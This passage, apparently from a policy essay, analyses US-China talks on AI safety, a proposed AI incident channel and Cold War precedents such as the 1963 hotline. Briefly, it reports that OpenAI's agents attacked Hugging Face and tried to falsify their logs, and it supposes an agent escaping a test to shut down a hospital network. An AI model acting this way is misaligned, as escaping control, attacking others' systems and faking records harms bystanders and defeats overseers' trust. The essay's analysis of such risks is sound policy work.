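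Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials "naturally view" American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". They had some reason to, because if both countries had agreed in 2024 to stop training larger models, American companies would have kept the better models. American officials, in turn, suspect that Beijing pleads weakness to win easier terms, as some in Washington believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and was in Geneva, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI as it claims. The participants who have spoken by name are American, and a Chinese delegate might describe the meeting differently.

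Six months later, in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment NSCAI had recommended seeking in 2021. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the White House's statement at the time covered only the decision to use the weapons. That narrower promise still allows AI in early-warning systems, which could mislead a president. Neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make the decision, so they gave up little by agreeing. Sullivan valued the agreement mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

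He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but found it "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested. The talks lapsed in 2025. That July the White House opened its AI Action Plan with the line about a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the line had hurt people in China arguing for guardrails. That comment is the most direct evidence that the wording itself does harm, though it is one person's impression. The line did not turn Beijing against international agreements in general, since Li Qiang proposed his world AI cooperation organization the same month.

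The Geneva talks are stronger evidence that rivalry obstructs coordination than that race rhetoric does. If the United States had kept its export controls but described AI as a partnership, the Chinese delegation would presumably still have complained about the controls. Sullivan blames the lapse in 2025 on an administration that saw little need for rules of any kind, which is a different obstacle from fear of losing to China.

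### The revival of 2026

Sharper competition in 2026 was not enough to prevent talks between the United States and China. In April the White House accused Chinese groups of copying American models by distillation on an industrial scale. Even so, officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos led the two governments to discuss reviving the emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

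Before the May summit between Trump and Xi, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. He attributed this to their belief in a winner-takes-all race. The summit seemed to prove him right, since the two leaders discussed guardrails but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

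The governments got further in September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first formal dialogue on AI, which *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, continue the dialogue by November, and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump went no further, saying at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In this instance the race framing limited coordination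 on safety, as its critics say it does.

His position had softened by November, although disputes continued in the weeks before the next summit. On the 13th, Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked visiting Americans for more cooperation on AI but objected to the overuse of security arguments, according to *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), from Vietnam's state radio, VOV. On the 16th, Washington announced its rule on Chinese companies' remote use of chips, and two Chinese ministries opposed the rule. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on the 19th. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described them holding hands and hugging briefly.

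The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. At the same press conference he said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026).

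The governments set the dialogue's next session for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Trump expects Xi at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) in the Russian weekly АиФ. That would be their fourth meeting of the year.

A president can evidently describe AI as a race and negotiate about its dangers in the same half-hour, so race framing does not rule out all coordination, though it may still delay or weaken agreements. The revival of talks is hard to interpret because fear of AI was only one of its causes. Both governments also wanted to extend a trade truce, and an agreement to talk about AI gave each summit something to announce.

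Two American analysts draw different conclusions from the size of the American lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence that the US is ahead gives him more room to approve talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel reported by VOA that competition complicates the talks because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both are right, a wider lead might make Washington more willing to talk but Beijing less willing to accept any limit that kept it in second place.

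Bessent says the military agreement has "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That is plausible for a promise that leaves each side free to build whatever it likes. It would be much less plausible for a limit on training, which would take something from whichever country was ahead. Chan considers an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and McGuire thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most that relations allow. Trump has given a second reason for resisting strict rules, which does not depend on competition with China. He told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

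### Two accounts of the same agreements

Washington and Beijing describe the September agreements in nearly the same words, apart from the name of the technology. They differ more about Shenzhen.

| Meeting and subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September: incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Washington, September: terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | The new forum is the "China-US AI Dialogue" |
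| Shenzhen, November: military use | Humans take part in any military decision AI makes, and AI takes no major action by itself | No mention of military systems |
| Shenzhen, November: wider rules | "Joint guardrails" | More coordination against AI risks, with AI always under human control |

Beijing has not contradicted Bessent, and its general phrase about human control is compatible with what he said. But the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. If China later used a weapon that chose its own targets, Washington would have little to cite except Bessent's interview.

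The Chinese phrase is vague even about the kind of danger. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi wants to guard against AI's "safety risks", while Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency as saying "security risks". Both are fair translations of *anquan*, which covers accidents as well as attacks.

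Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. He said first that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and then that no major operation should start without a human. The first version would forbid ship guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, which both navies have. Under the second, a general could approve an air campaign and then let software pick every target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

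Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the looser version. China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA. For the United States, Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting. Liao wants officials to work out concrete scenarios in which an AI error could start or prolong a war. This would at least show them which decisions most need a human.

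### Wider forums

The United States and China have also met in larger groups. At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, both signed a declaration warning that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In 2024 each supported the other's AI resolution at the United Nations General Assembly, the American one on safe and trustworthy AI and the Chinese one on help for poorer countries. Washington was tightening its chip controls during the same period.

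At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States refused. The declaration contained no binding limits and little about catastrophic risk, so the refusal did less harm to safety than the headlines suggested. It is better evidence of the American attitude to international rules than of racing defeating cooperation, though it is often cited as proof of the latter. JD Vance's speech at the summit supports that common reading, since he argued against heavy regulation and warned other governments about working with authoritarian ones. Trump showed the same attitude to international rules in Shenzhen when he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", even as he agreed with Xi to hold bilateral talks.

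China officially prefers the larger forums. Asked whether the new bilateral dialogue meant a change of position, a foreign ministry spokesman replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). The United States has moved away from such forums. In July, sources told Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, that it had hollowed out the summit's agenda and saw the event as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi.

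Rivalry can even encourage coordination among countries on the same side. In mid-November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from adversaries. The Hong Kong financial news service 經濟通 reports in *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026) that they plan joint working groups, including one on AI safety and resilience. Beijing complained about exclusive "small circles". The ten countries may well agree on useful tests, but they will have written them without China, the only country with developers close behind the Americans.

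### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company's agent breaks out of a test and shuts down a hospital network in Shanghai. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to an American data centre within hours, but they cannot tell from that alone whether an agent escaped by accident or the NSA attacked. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not deliberate.

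Washington can't explain an AI incident to Beijing until it knows what happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Without such rules, an American company's lawyers might spend a week deciding what to admit while Chinese officials drew their own conclusions.

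The governments would then need to decide which incidents to report to each other. Axios's Berkowitz noted in September that they had not made this clear. Triolo suggests including cases where an autonomous agent gains unauthorized access to computers in either country. Chan would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as the hospital. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

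A rough calculation shows why the two governments should agree in advance on which incidents to report. Suppose that if Washington keeps quiet about the hospital, there is a 5 per cent chance that Beijing will take it for an attack and retaliate, causing 1,000 units of harm. Reporting it lowers the chance to 1 per cent, but the embarrassment and exposed weaknesses cause 20 units of harm. The expected harm is then 50 from silence and 30 from reporting, so Washington has its own reasons to report. Now suppose the agent only copied some files, and the chance of retaliation was never more than 1 per cent. The expected harm is then at most 10 from silence and at least 20 from reporting. Without an agreement, governments would keep such cases secret, although the other side would like to know about them and could learn from them. An agreed threshold would commit both to reporting some incidents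 that they would rather hide.

Triolo also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff at each end, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. So far the senior officials in charge have been a treasury secretary and a vice premier who handle trade. They can negotiate an agreement, but they are unlikely to be able to read a server log during an incident. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, so the staff would need authority to wake people up.

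The hardest part is being believed, because a government that had ordered an attack would also want to call it an accident. Suppose Chinese analysts think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and that Washington reports every real accident but also claims an accident after half of its attacks. Out of 100 intrusions, Beijing would hear 50 true claims and 25 false ones, so each claim would have a two-in-three chance of being true. If Washington had to supply records that Chinese engineers could check, and could forge them after only one attack in ten, there would be 50 true claims and 5 false ones, and the chance would rise to about 91 per cent.

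Records convincing enough to do this might also reveal how the company's model works, or which software flaw the agent used. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in a tense period will depend on how the two sides protect such information. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify the logs of what they had done, so an American official could also pass on false records unknowingly.

### The hotline of 1963

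American officials have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. That line carried typed messages rather than calls, so that translators could work carefully. The United States and the Soviet Union created it after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Americans took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing a settlement. The two governments signed an agreement on the line in June 1963 and opened it that August.

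Even this simple link raised a secrecy problem, because neither side wanted to show the other its cipher machines. The engineers used tapes of random characters as keys. Each embassy delivered its country's tapes, and each key was used only once. This protected the messages without revealing anything about either side's other codes. Nobody has found an equally neat way to prove that an AI agent acted by itself while keeping everything valuable about the agent secret.

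The hotline did not slow the arms race. The American nuclear stockpile kept growing until the late 1960s and the Soviet one until the 1980s. Each government wanted to win the race but also to avoid being destroyed because of a misunderstanding, and the hotline served the second aim without affecting the first. This case is evidence against the claim that rivals in a race cannot coordinate on safety.

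In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. An AI alert would also be meant to explain an event before the other side mistakes it for an attack. It would be harder to verify, however, because the Soviets could watch the aircraft but a Chinese hospital could not observe an AI agent's goals.

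The 1963 agreement did not specify which incidents the governments had to report. They added such a duty in 1971, promising to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. By that standard, two months without a threshold for AI incidents is not a long delay. But governments owned the nuclear weapons and knew where they were, while the AI agents belong to private companies that have sometimes been slow to notice what the agents were doing.

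American experience with China is less encouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his counterpart over an existing secure line, but Beijing declined. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. Chinese leaders seem to cut off talks when relations are bad, which is when an incident channel matters most.

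The AI dialogue may be vulnerable because it grew out of the trade talks, and the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng. If the truce collapsed, Beijing could suspend the dialogue too. Beijing protested against the chip rule of 16 November but did not cancel the summit, though a crisis over Taiwan would be a much bigger test.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

A hotline requires little trust, since a government gains no secret advantage by ceasing to use it. A ban requires more because a government could benefit from secretly breaking it. In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. They promised not to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but they set up no inspections.

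The Soviet Union then expanded its programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

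The White House cites the ban on biological weapons as a precedent for mutual restraint, but its record is mixed. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, violated it for almost 20 years. The United States lost less from the cheating than it might have, because President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly on the grounds that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary for deterrence. The treaty also helped to make biological weapons disreputable, which has presumably discouraged some other governments from building them. An agreement that nobody can verify may be worth having when cheating brings only a modest advantage, but it could be very dangerous for whoever keeps it if cheating could bring a decisive one.

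Like the convention, the military understanding from Shenzhen cannot be checked from outside. A satellite photograph of a drone doesn't show whether an officer approved the strike. Both governments still have their own reasons to comply, because no leader wants a machine to start a war by mistake. That incentive is strongest for nuclear weapons and would be weaker for a drone swarm, where waiting for a human might lose the battle.

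A limit on frontier training would be harder to sustain. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The leading country is about seven months ahead, so a rival that cheated for a year could go from behind to well ahead. Officials who believe that the first to reach superintelligence wins for good would find that risk intolerable. The race framing probably does block coordination here, because it makes cheating seem so valuable that no realistic inspection seems good enough.

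Agreements about testing lie between these extremes. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods of evaluating advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri, who also wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese news site Caixin (财新网), that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Each country could partly check whether the other kept such a promise. American engineers can download a Chinese open-weight model on the day it is released and test whether it will help design a pathogen. Chinese engineers could run the same test on an American model through a customer account, if its developer let them have one.

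Neither could check a model that a company kept for its own use. That gap would matter more if developers began to withhold their best systems. Sam Bresnick of CSET suggests starting with easier talks about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. An American rule requiring companies to report incidents, for example, would protect Americans even if Beijing refused to talk.
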